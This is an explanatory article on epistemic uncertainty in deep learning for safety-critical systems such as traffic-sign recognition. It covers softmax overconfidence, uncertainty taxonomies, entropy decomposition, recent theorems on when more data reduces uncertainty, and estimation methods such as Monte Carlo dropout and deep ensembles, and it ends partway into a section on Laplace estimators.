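# Reducing epistemic uncertainty in deep learning and showing that what remains is acceptable for safety

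## What is epistemic uncertainty, and why does safety depend on it?

Epistemic uncertainty, often called model uncertainty, is uncertainty about a prediction due to the model's lack of knowledge. In deep learning it arises because engineers fit a neural network, a function with up to billions of adjustable weights, to a limited set of examples. Many settings of the weights fit those examples about equally well but give different outputs on inputs unlike them, and engineers can't tell from the examples which output is correct.

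Epistemic uncertainty matters in practice wherever people or machines act on a model's output. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that a model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, so its answer may go unquestioned. If the model reports high uncertainty instead, a person has time to intervene.

### What a classifier outputs

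Consider a network in a car that assigns each camera image of a traffic sign to one of several classes. Its last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then turns the raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a network gives three classes raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, their softmax scores are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the first class, and engineers commonly read the 0.936 as its confidence.

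The arithmetic does not fully support that reading. A softmax score is a share of a fixed total, so it depends only on the gaps between the raw scores, and subtracting 100 from all three leaves it unchanged. No share is set aside for "none of these". *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives three reasons why the scores are an inadequate measure of confidence: training is partly random, so a second run can end with different weights; more than one label may fit an input; and an input may come from outside the training data altogether.

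*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the last of these with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training data cover a short interval, and the fitted function continues beyond it. Passing this single function through the softmax puts a point far outside the interval in class 1 with probability 1, although no training example is near it. Passing the whole range of plausible functions through the softmax instead gives an output that reflects how little the data constrain the function there.

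Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this behaviour for a large family of networks, those built on the ReLU, the activation function max{0, t}. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in one region. From then on, the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to α, and the largest softmax score approaches 1. The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights and covers almost every starting point x. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant, a common repair for overconfidence, does not stop the growth. In networks whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, the scores instead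 approach an even split over the classes far from the data. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, such as those from cameras, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled without limit.

Real images still produce the same kind of error. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) shows ResNet50, a standard image classifier, misclassifying pictures from a deliberately difficult collection with confidences of 86.9% and 94.95%. An uncertainty-aware variant also made errors, but with confidences of 32.93% and 3.96%. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

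Softmax confidence does, however, carry some information about whether an input is unfamiliar. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports that it separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 84% in one case. This means that a randomly chosen familiar input had an 84% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, compared with 50% for guessing. About one pair in six was still ranked the wrong way round. The analysis also concentrates on datasets where the right label is rarely in doubt. Images of roads at dusk are more often ambiguous, so a low score there can reflect either ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

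### Three kinds of uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2020), a paper on highly automated driving from the supplier Bosch, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty by their origin.

Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the process generating the data were fully known. A distant speed-limit sign may cover so few pixels that a 30 and an 80 produce the same image. Even the best possible classifier could then only output the proportion of such images that show each limit.

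Epistemic uncertainty comes from shortcomings in a model or its training data. Suppose the training set holds thousands of clean stop signs and hardly any under snow. A driver would still recognise a snow-covered sign by its octagonal shape, but the network's output depends on which of the many weight settings that fit the training data it happened to reach. Training on photographs of snow-covered signs would narrow the choice. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025) lists insufficient data, limited model capacity and a poor representation of the inputs as sources of epistemic uncertainty.

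Ontological uncertainty means that the model itself is incomplete. If developers fix a list of sign classes and a city later puts up a sign for a new kind of traffic zone, the model has no output for that sign, and more photographs of the listed classes will not add one. In Gansch and Adee's example, someone records the positions of two planets. Each observation improves the estimate of where the planets probably are, so epistemic uncertainty shrinks, but a third planet that nobody had thought of would make the whole model wrong.

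The three types of uncertainty are not sharply separated. Gansch and Adee admit that epistemic and ontological uncertainty overlap. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty its correctness, and that the degree of surprise at a new observation helps to tell them apart. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the system's design. A sharper camera would separate the 30 from the 80, so the model could learn from what had counted as noise. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the same variability can be either, depending on the class of model and the features it receives. Textbooks often call epistemic uncertainty the "reducible" part, although researchers dispute how much of it more data can remove.

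### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the first two kinds starts from several networks instead of one. In a deep ensemble, engineers train M networks separately on the same task, then average and compare their predictions. Write p₁ to p_M for the members' softmax outputs on one input and p̄ for their mean. The entropy of a prediction, H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the probability is evenly spread. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The entropy of the mean prediction splits exactly into two terms:

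$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The average on the right is the expected entropy, which measures the uncertainty within the members' individual outputs and is conventionally read as aleatoric. The remainder I is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how far the members' outputs lie from their common mean, is never negative, and is conventionally read as epistemic. In Bayesian terms, the members stand in for samples from the posterior, the distribution over weights that remains plausible given the training data. In the textbook account, this distribution would concentrate with unlimited data, and I would vanish.

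Two ensembles for a two-class problem show what the split adds. In ensemble A, every member outputs 0.5/0.5. In ensemble B, half the members output 0.99/0.01 and the other half output 0.01/0.99.

| | Mean output | Total entropy (nats) | Expected entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Ensemble B | 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

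The total uncertainty is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in both rows because the mean output is the same. Each member of B has an entropy of −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) ≈ 0.056, which leaves 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637 for the epistemic term. Ensemble A corresponds to the distant speed-limit sign, where the car gains most by driving closer. Ensemble B corresponds to the snow-covered stop sign, where the developers need different training images.

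An engineer who had trained only one member of B would have seen a score of 0.99 and no sign of a problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025), a paper on laser-scanner data, criticizes softmax scores like this one for mixing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites similar conclusions from earlier papers, including one from 2020 that softmax scores reliably capture only aleatoric uncertainty.

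The 0.637 is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and it can differ from the uncertainty itself. For example, if all members gave a probability of 0.99 to the same wrong class, the mutual information would be zero. The formula also has no term for ontological uncertainty, so a sign of a kind not in the class list raises the estimate only if the members happen to disagree on it.

### Safety as the reduction of risk and uncertainty

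Safety engineers had to deal with missing knowledge long before neural networks. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) starts from decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table decides under risk because the probabilities are known. Someone choosing between two dinner parties decides under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or imprecise and sometimes even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

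Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson argues that a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Engineers use safety factors for the same reason. Designing a bridge for twice its maximum load guards against heavy traffic and weak steel, but also against unknown failure mechanisms and errors in the theory, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for its own mistakes.

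Möller (2005) concluded in *Analysing Safety* that the traditional definition of safety as the inverse of risk leaves out deficiencies in knowledge, since every statement of a risk is an estimate. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), holds that common engineering principles make full sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) examined 24 such principles, from inherently safe design to procedural safeguards, and found that distinguishing uncertainty from risk helps explain important aspects of them.

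*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) applies this definition to learned models, where safety means reducing "both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms". An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only above some threshold of severity, so missing a stop sign counts but misreading a parking sign may not.

Standard training addresses only the first half. It looks for a function h with a low risk R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)], the expected loss over inputs X and labels Y. Since nobody knows the true distribution, the algorithm minimises the average loss over the m training examples instead. Test accuracy is the same kind of average: one minus the mean loss on the test images, with each error counting as 1. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe several ways in which such averages fall short:

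- The examples may come from a different distribution than the inputs in use, and the developers may have no means of finding out what the difference is.
- Even a faithful sample can leave rare regions empty. There the output depends entirely on the inductive bias, the preference for certain functions that comes with the choice of model.
- A deployed system meets a finite number of cases, so its actual losses can exceed the expected loss even when h is optimal.
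- The loss measures a distance between labels, whereas harm depends on what happens to people.

Suppose a test set of 10,000 signs contains 20 snow-covered stop signs, and a network misreads all 20 but reads the rest correctly. Its test accuracy is 99.8%. Its accuracy on the road depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. On a winter route where one sign in twenty is a snow-covered stop sign, the same network is 95% accurate, and every error is a missed stop sign.

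As a counterpart to a safety margin, Varshney proposes planning for the worst case. Let θ stand for whatever the developers do not know, such as the share of snow-covered signs. They choose the model h to limit the largest possible gap between its risk, R(h, θ), and R*(θ), the lowest risk they could have reached had they known θ. Varshney adds that the maximum test error matters more than the average for a diagnostic model that will see only a handful of patients.

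Some decision theorists reject this premise. They hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would reduce safety to a matter of expected cost. Varshney acknowledges this position but keeps the distinction between risk and epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement matters little in the snow example, because a developer without pictures of snow can write down a probability of error, but the number will come from the developer's assumptions. Hansson makes the more useful qualification that reducing uncertainty is in itself a gain in knowledge, and that it helps safety by placing tighter bounds on the risk, which permits better decisions. Resources for reducing uncertainty should therefore go where errors can cause harm.

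A system can discard low-confidence outputs and call in a person, but the way softmax scores behave weakens this precaution. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that this "reject option" treats distance from the boundary between classes as a measure of confidence, which is reasonable where training examples are dense, but the distance is fairly meaningless where there are none. They would therefore send rare combinations of features to a human examiner every time. A car with milliseconds to react cannot wait for a person, so it needs some orderly way of stopping.

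### Four groups of means, and the limits of the domain

Gansch and Adee sort the available countermeasures into four groups, modelled on an established scheme for handling faults in computer systems.

- **Prevention** avoids the uncertainty, for example through simpler architectures or a narrower field of use.
- **Removal** reduces it, during development through safety analysis or after release through observation in the field.
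- **Tolerance** keeps the system safe despite it, with overlapping sensors or with components that detect their own uncertainty.
- **Forecasting** estimates how much is present and how much will appear later, which the decision to release a product requires.

Gansch and Adee give priority to preventing uncertainty because prevention makes further measures unnecessary. On open roads, however, prevention and removal are not enough, and the system also needs to tolerate situations that nobody foresaw. Tolerance is weak against ontological uncertainty because developers can build in only what they know, so Gansch and Adee prefer to remove this kind of uncertainty while the system is in use.

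The main means of prevention is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a function is meant to work. For a driving function, these may include road types, speeds, weather and light. If the manufacturer excludes snowfall and snow-covered roads, the function no longer has to read signs under snow. But the car must then recognise these conditions and hand over control or stop, so part of the difficulty shifts to detecting snow.

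An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the network was trained on. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) report in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* that definitions vary. Some authors mean any data from a different distribution and allow for degrees of distance. Others mean only classes missing from the training set, which the network could not learn from more training on the existing classes. Both definitions cover the sign for the new traffic zone, but only the broader one covers the snow-covered stop sign. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, raises a harder case, in which the training data contain the feature combinations (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A) but never (B, B). For example, a dataset could include clear days, snowy days and clear nights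 but no snowy nights. Is (B, B) out-of-distribution, even when the model performs well on it?

The ODD, which the manufacturer declares, can differ from the training distribution, which depends on the images the developers collected. If the ODD permits winter driving but all the training images were taken in summer, a snow-covered stop sign is inside the ODD but out-of-distribution. The car is then operating as intended, so the rules on where and when it may drive do not keep the network from having to read that sign.

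## Which part of epistemic uncertainty can more data remove?

By the textbook definition, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. The standard wording comes from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which describes it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a widely used survey, organises the field by the same criterion. More recently, *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, also says that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow. However, a developer whose training images all come from summer could add another million summer images and still learn little about snow-covered stop signs.

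In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give a more cautious definition. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the modeller sees none. The division therefore depends on the chosen model, as Gillis and Trappenberg also stress for deep learning. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, adds that reducibility depends heavily on what counts as knowledge.

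In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) turned these informal objections into a proof by constructing a case in which the textbook definition contradicts the usual measure.

### A hidden fact about an unseen region

The construction has two regions of inputs, 0 and 1. All the training samples come from region 0, but the model has to predict a label in region 1. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of J. In region 1, the label equals J. For traffic signs, region 0 could be summer roads, region 1 snowy roads, and J some fact about snow-covered signs that can't be learned from summer images.

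Young applies the entropy split described earlier, with J in place of the choice of ensemble member. Write D_n for the n training samples and Y★ for the label to predict:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,H(Y_\star \mid J, D_n)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n)}_{\text{epistemic, } EU(n)}$$

The epistemic term is how much learning J would reduce uncertainty about the label, on average. It is defined for an ideal observer who draws every possible conclusion from the data, so it does not yet include training errors. Young's first theorem follows in four steps.

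1. Without any data, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the total uncertainty is log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.
2. Anyone who knew J would know the label. The aleatoric term is therefore zero, and all 0.693 nats are epistemic.
3. Any given sequence of coin flips in region 0 is exactly as probable when J is 0 as when J is 1. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities for J stay at 50/50 after ten samples and after ten million, and EU(n) stays at log 2.
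4. One labelled sample from region 1 equals J. After it, the observer knows J and the epistemic term is zero.

Whether an uncertainty is reducible thus depends on which data the developer can collect. Young calls a set of possible collection plans an acquisition class 𝒜, and writes EU_∞^𝒜 for the lowest epistemic term that plans in this set can approach. Let 𝒜_ρ be the plans that only draw more samples from the training distribution ρ, and 𝒜′ a wider set that includes other sources. Uncertainty then has three parts:

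- **Aleatoric** uncertainty remains even for someone who knows J.
- **Sample-reducible** epistemic uncertainty, EU(n) − EU_∞^𝒜ρ, disappears with enough data from the same source.
- **Mechanism-reducible** epistemic uncertainty, EU_∞^𝒜ρ − EU_∞^𝒜′, disappears only if the developer changes where the data come from.

The summer-trained network's uncertainty about a sign that appears in only a few of its training images is mostly sample-reducible, while its uncertainty about signs under snow is mostly mechanism-reducible.

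### Why the measure and the definition conflict

Researchers commonly measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual-information term, while also accepting the textbook definition of it as the part that vanishes with more training data. Young's third theorem is that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. In the two-region case, all 0.693 nats are epistemic by the measure. More training data removes none of this uncertainty, so by the definition it is not epistemic, and with only two categories it would have to be aleatoric. But the aleatoric term is zero, and one observation can remove the uncertainty, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

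One option is to stop using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests several competing definitions on an example much like Young's, in which a learner has narrowed the possible models down to two that make opposite predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum by the mutual-information measure, but close to zero by definitions that count how many models remain plausible. A safety engineer would have little use for the near-zero value here, because the two remaining models disagree about the label that matters.

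More often, defenders of the definition reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same data. Parts of the literature support them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen allowed from the start for reducing uncertainty by refining models. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also includes better modelling and theory as ways to reduce it. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, explains that risk assessors think of collecting different types of data, whereas particle physicists usually ask how an uncertainty changes with more data from a fixed experimental design.

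The reply is reasonable, but it abandons the definition as written. Anyone who calls an uncertainty reducible must now also say which data would reduce it, which is the reason for the three-part division. If any data can count, including a direct observation of J, then "reducible" means only "would vanish if we knew J", and the definition repeats the measure.

Young accepts that few researchers would defend the literal definition, but argues that many still build it into their tools. When estimated epistemic uncertainty is high, some systems collect more samples from the same distribution. Some papers validate an estimator by showing that its output falls as the dataset grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this decline built into its formula. In all three cases, the engineer assumes that the data will keep coming from the same source.

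Young credits the underlying observation to Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others, but the proof and the rates are new. The paper dates from June 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or extend it. Its experiments use small synthetic problems and no camera images. The construction is also idealised in a way that matters for perception, because region 0 contains no information about region 1, whereas summer images of stop signs show the octagonal shape that a driver recognises under snow. In real cases, the source data contains some of the useful information, but not all of it.

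### Ten deliberate samples or a million ordinary ones

A version with noisy labels shows how much each kind of data is worth. In region 1 the label now agrees with J only with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, someone who knew J would still predict one label in ten wrongly, which leaves an aleatoric term of

$$h(0.1) = -(0.1 \ln 0.1 + 0.9 \ln 0.9) \approx 0.325 \text{ nats}.$$

The epistemic term is the remainder, 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.368 nats. As before, samples from region 0 leave it unchanged.

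One label from region 1 raises the probability of one value of J from 50% to 90%. The next label in that region then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of being the same, which corresponds to a total entropy of 0.471 nats. Subtracting the aleatoric 0.325 leaves 0.146. For k such labels, Young's second theorem gives an upper limit:

$$EU_k \le \left(2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\right)^k = 0.6^k$$

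The number 0.6 measures how much the two possible label distributions overlap. It would be 1 if they were identical, and no number of labels could then distinguish them. With ten labels, the limit falls to 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 nats.

Ordinary data collection seldom misses a condition altogether, so Young next lets a small share η of the ordinary samples come from region 1. However small η is, unlimited sampling then removes the epistemic term completely. Strictly speaking, all of it has become sample-reducible. With a finite budget, little may have changed. Young proves that at least a quarter of the original 0.368 nats remains as long as

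$$n\,\eta\,(1-2\varepsilon)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If region 1 makes up one sample in 100,000, the condition holds up to n = 0.5 / (0.00001 × 0.64), or about 78,000 samples, and at least 0.092 nats remain until then. This limit is cautious because there is a 46% chance that 78,000 samples include none from region 1, in which case the full 0.368 nats remain.

| Data collected | Epistemic term in region 1 (nats) |
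|---|---|
| Any number of samples from region 0 | 0.368 |
| 1 label from region 1 | 0.146 |
| 10 labels from region 1 | at most 0.006 |
| 78,000 ordinary samples, 1 in 100,000 of them from region 1 | at least 0.092 |
| 1.3 million such samples | at most 0.006 |

Ten labels are enough here only because a single bit is unknown. A network would need more than ten photographs to learn what signs look like under snow. The dependence on η holds more generally. If a condition is ten times rarer, ordinary collection needs about ten times as many samples for the same reduction in uncertainty, but the number of deliberately chosen samples stays the same.

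Ordinary driving is therefore an inefficient way to learn about rare hazards. If a condition affects one sign in 100,000, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each read 100 signs a day will meet it once a day on average. Yet a training set of 78,000 signs will contain fewer than one example on average, and a test set of 10,000 signs from the same roads will most likely contain none, in which case the test result would be the same whether the network handles the condition well or badly. Developers who know about the condition can look for it in winter, stage it on a test track or buy images of it. Ordinary driving is still useful for discovering conditions that developers do not know about and so cannot plan to collect.

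### When extra data raises the epistemic term

Young's fourth theorem gives the exact value of one more observation Z, from whatever source:

$$\Delta EU(Z) = \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid D_n) - \mathbb{E}\,I(J; Z \mid Y_\star, D_n)$$

The left side is the expected reduction in the epistemic term. The first quantity on the right is the information that Z provides about J, and the second is the information that Z would still provide about J to someone who already knew the label Y★. In the noiseless construction, a label from region 1 provides log 2 (0.693 nats) of information about J, but none to someone who already knows Y★, so the expected reduction is the full 0.693 nats. A label from region 0 provides no information about J in either case, so the expected reduction is zero.

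The second quantity can also be larger than the first, in which case data raises the epistemic term. In Young's simplest example, J and the label Y★ are independent coin flips, and a sensor reports only whether they differ. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict Y★, so the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.693 nats. After the report, J determines Y★. For example, if the sensor reported a difference and J is 0, Y★ must be 1. All 0.693 nats have therefore moved from the aleatoric term to the epistemic term, while the total uncertainty about Y★ is unchanged.

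Total uncertainty cannot rise on average, because an additional observation never increases expected entropy. If the epistemic term rises on average, the term counted as aleatoric must therefore fall on average by at least as much. That fall requires the observation and the label to remain related once J is known. In the two-region construction they do not, so ordinary samples leave the epistemic term unchanged.

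Young's main demonstration uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. Two candidate processes are identical over the training range, from −3 to 3, and differ in amplitude beyond it. For a prediction at 4, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training points to 0.0145 with 32, and the increase appeared in all ten repetitions. The increase is small, and it depends on defining J as only the choice between the two amplitudes. This definition puts uncertainty about the function for a given amplitude in the "aleatoric" term, although more data can reduce it. Young's statement that data from the training distribution "generically increases" mechanism-reducible uncertainty is therefore best read narrowly, since the prediction as a whole does not get worse.

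The identity is still useful in practice. It shows that methods that choose new training examples only for their information about the model can pick some that do not improve the prediction at hand. It also provides a statistical test of whether ordinary data contain information about J. If they contain none, the epistemic term cannot fall as the dataset grows, so a clear fall shows that they contain some. In Young's trials, the test detected this information in all ten runs where it was present and gave no false positives in the ten runs where it was absent. A flat curve does not show that the information is absent, because a very slow decline looks the same. The test also needs reliable values of the epistemic term. These are available in synthetic problems, but Young argues that disagreement within an ensemble cannot provide them for a trained network.

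### Errors of the model class and of training

The ideal observer in these theorems makes no mistakes with the data, but real training does, and some of its errors persist with any amount of data. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to points on the curve y = x², with x values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As the number of points grows, the fitted line approaches y = x − 1/6, which gives −1/6 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Ten engineers with separate large samples would get nearly the same line, so their predictions would agree closely and be wrong by about the same amount.

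This is model misspecification, which means that the class of models contains no correct one. The engineer with the straight line needs a curve rather than more data points. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The ICLR post describes one camp that counts it as aleatoric, because even the best model in the class would still have it after infinite data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that choosing a stronger class of models would reduce it, which makes it epistemic. The second view fits safety work better, since calling the error aleatoric would suggest that nothing can be done about it.

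Statisticians separate such errors into variance and bias. Variance is how much the prediction would change with another training set. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the best possible one. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) derive this split for linear regression with a ridge penalty, a term that keeps the weights small. The prediction equals that of the best linear model plus three deviations: a random error from noisy labels, a misspecification error, and a shrinkage caused by the penalty. Misspecification, such as fitting a line to a curve, also adds to the variance. On the curve y = x², a line fitted at small positive x is flatter than one fitted at larger x, so the result depends on which inputs were in the sample. Nodet and George extend the analysis to neural networks by treating a trained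 network as linear in small changes to its weights. They estimate only the variance, because calculating the bias would require the best possible prediction, which is unknown.

The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind affects these sources differently.

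| Source | What it consists of | Effect of more data from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of the same size would give a different network | Shrinks |
| Procedural uncertainty | Other starting weights or another order of the data would give a different network | Can remain even with infinite data, though averaging several networks reduces it |
| Estimation bias | The average trained network differs from the best one in its class | Shrinks where small samples are the cause, but strong regularisation can maintain it |
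| Approximation error | The best network in the class differs from the truth | None |
| Distributional uncertainty | Conditions in use differ from those in training | None, unless the source also covers the new conditions |

Approximation error is the problem with the straight line. Jiménez and colleagues consider it less important for deep networks, many of which can in theory approximate almost any function. They think estimation bias deserves more attention, because every practical network needs regularisation. Regularisation, such as the ridge penalty, restricts a network to stop it from fitting noise, but it can also smooth away real detail.

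The usual estimates measure how much several plausible predictions differ, so they leave out both kinds of bias. To show the consequences, Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly with very little noise on the left and varies smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. The networks missed the true curve on the left, but the epistemic estimate there stayed low and the aleatoric estimate was far too high.

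This happens because each network learns the noise level from its own errors. If the true noise has a variance of 0.01 and the prediction differs from the true mean by 0.5, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26, and the network learns this as its noise variance. A developer who trusted this figure would attribute the error to the sensor or accept it as unavoidable, even though weaker regularisation or a different model might have removed most of it.

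For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty and assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Young shows that the spread of an ensemble can also exceed the true uncertainty, so treating it as a lower bound is a sensible precaution but not a guarantee. Held-out data can expose bias only on the kinds of input they include. To find a systematic error on snow-covered stop signs, developers need labelled images of them for testing as well as training.

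## How is epistemic uncertainty estimated in a trained network?

Labelled test images can show a developer where a network goes wrong, but a car on the road needs an epistemic uncertainty estimate for every new, unlabelled image. Most methods take several predictions that fit the training data about equally well and measure how much they differ. The methods vary in how they produce these predictions, how much computation they need, and whether the developer has to retrain the network.

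### Averaging over weights

Bayesian inference provides the ideal that most of these methods approximate. The engineer starts with a prior p(w), a distribution over weight settings before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior p(w | D). To predict a label y for an input x, the engineer averages the outputs of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

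$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network. If the network has ten million weights, the integral is over ten million dimensions, and the posterior has no simple formula. Engineers therefore average over a limited number M of weight settings drawn from an approximation to the posterior.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe two general ways to sample weights from the posterior. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and fits it during training. Each weight then needs a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights step by step and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It represents the posterior more faithfully but is very slow. Researchers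 have used it to compute reference posteriors, and faster approximations often differ substantially from them.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani's dropout paper, which they presented at a conference in 2016, showed that leaving it on amounts to an approximate form of variational inference. The procedure is short:

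1. Train one network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
2. For each new image, keep dropout on and run the network T times. Every run switches off different units and so acts as a different weight setting.
3. Average the T softmax outputs to get the prediction, and measure their disagreement to get the epistemic estimate.

A network that already uses dropout needs no further training, but each image takes T passes instead of one.

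Standard dropout works less well in convolutional networks, a common type for images, because neighbouring units carry much the same information. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, switch off whole blocks of layers instead. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add their output to their input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\, F_l(x_l)$$

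Here F_l is the computation in block l, and b_l is a random number that is 1 if the block is active and 0 if it is not. An inactive block passes its input on unchanged, so the network's depth varies from run to run.

Müller and colleagues tested this on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, by fine-tuning three trained object detectors with the random layers active. The fairest comparison with dropout is on RT-DETRx, where both methods used the same layers, drop rate, confidence threshold and number of passes (20). Dropout detected objects more accurately, with a mean average precision of 0.484 against 0.463 for stochastic depth, but stochastic depth ranked detections by uncertainty better. When the most uncertain detections were rejected step by step, the accuracy of the rest averaged 0.784 with stochastic depth and 0.726 with dropout. DropBlock, which switches off connected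 patches of the image features, reached 0.813 on this measure but lowered mean average precision to 0.420.

On the detector YOLOv8x, the ranking scores were further apart, at 0.778 for stochastic depth and 0.668 for dropout. But the two methods used different confidence thresholds, and the threshold had more effect than any other setting. Müller and colleagues also picked the best configuration of each method after trying many, so the scores are somewhat too high.

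The uncertainty score in all these tests was the entropy of the averaged output, which measures total uncertainty, so the tests can't show how well either method isolates the epistemic part. On a version of the dataset with bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, accuracy fell sharply while entropy rose only slightly for every method.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. The M members start training from different random weights, and every new image runs through all of them. If p_{m,k} is the probability that member m gives to class k, and p̄_k is the mean over the members, their disagreement is

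$$I = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p_{m,k}\,\ln\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

The disagreement between members equals the mutual information in the entropy split described earlier. Suppose five members assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to "stop sign" and the remainder to the same other class. The mean probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.611 nats, and the members' own entropies average 0.487 nats. The disagreement is the difference, 0.124 nats.

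An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much memory as a single network, and five times as much computation for training and for each image. The benefit is diversity, because independent training runs can end in separate regions of the weight space that all fit the data, whereas dropout varies a single solution. In Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, ensembles of fully separate networks consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates.

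Several ensemble variants save computing resources by sharing weights, a network or a training run among their members. Batch ensembles use one common set of weights and give each member a small correction to it. Packed ensembles run several small networks side by side within one. Snapshot ensembles save copies of a network at different points in one training run, which reduces the computation needed for training, but each image still needs a pass through every copy.

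### Laplace and other linearised estimators

A developer with one trained network can instead examine how tightly the training data constrain its weights. The data constrain a weight tightly if a small change to it makes the training loss rise steeply. If the loss hardly changes, many other values would have fitted the data about as well.

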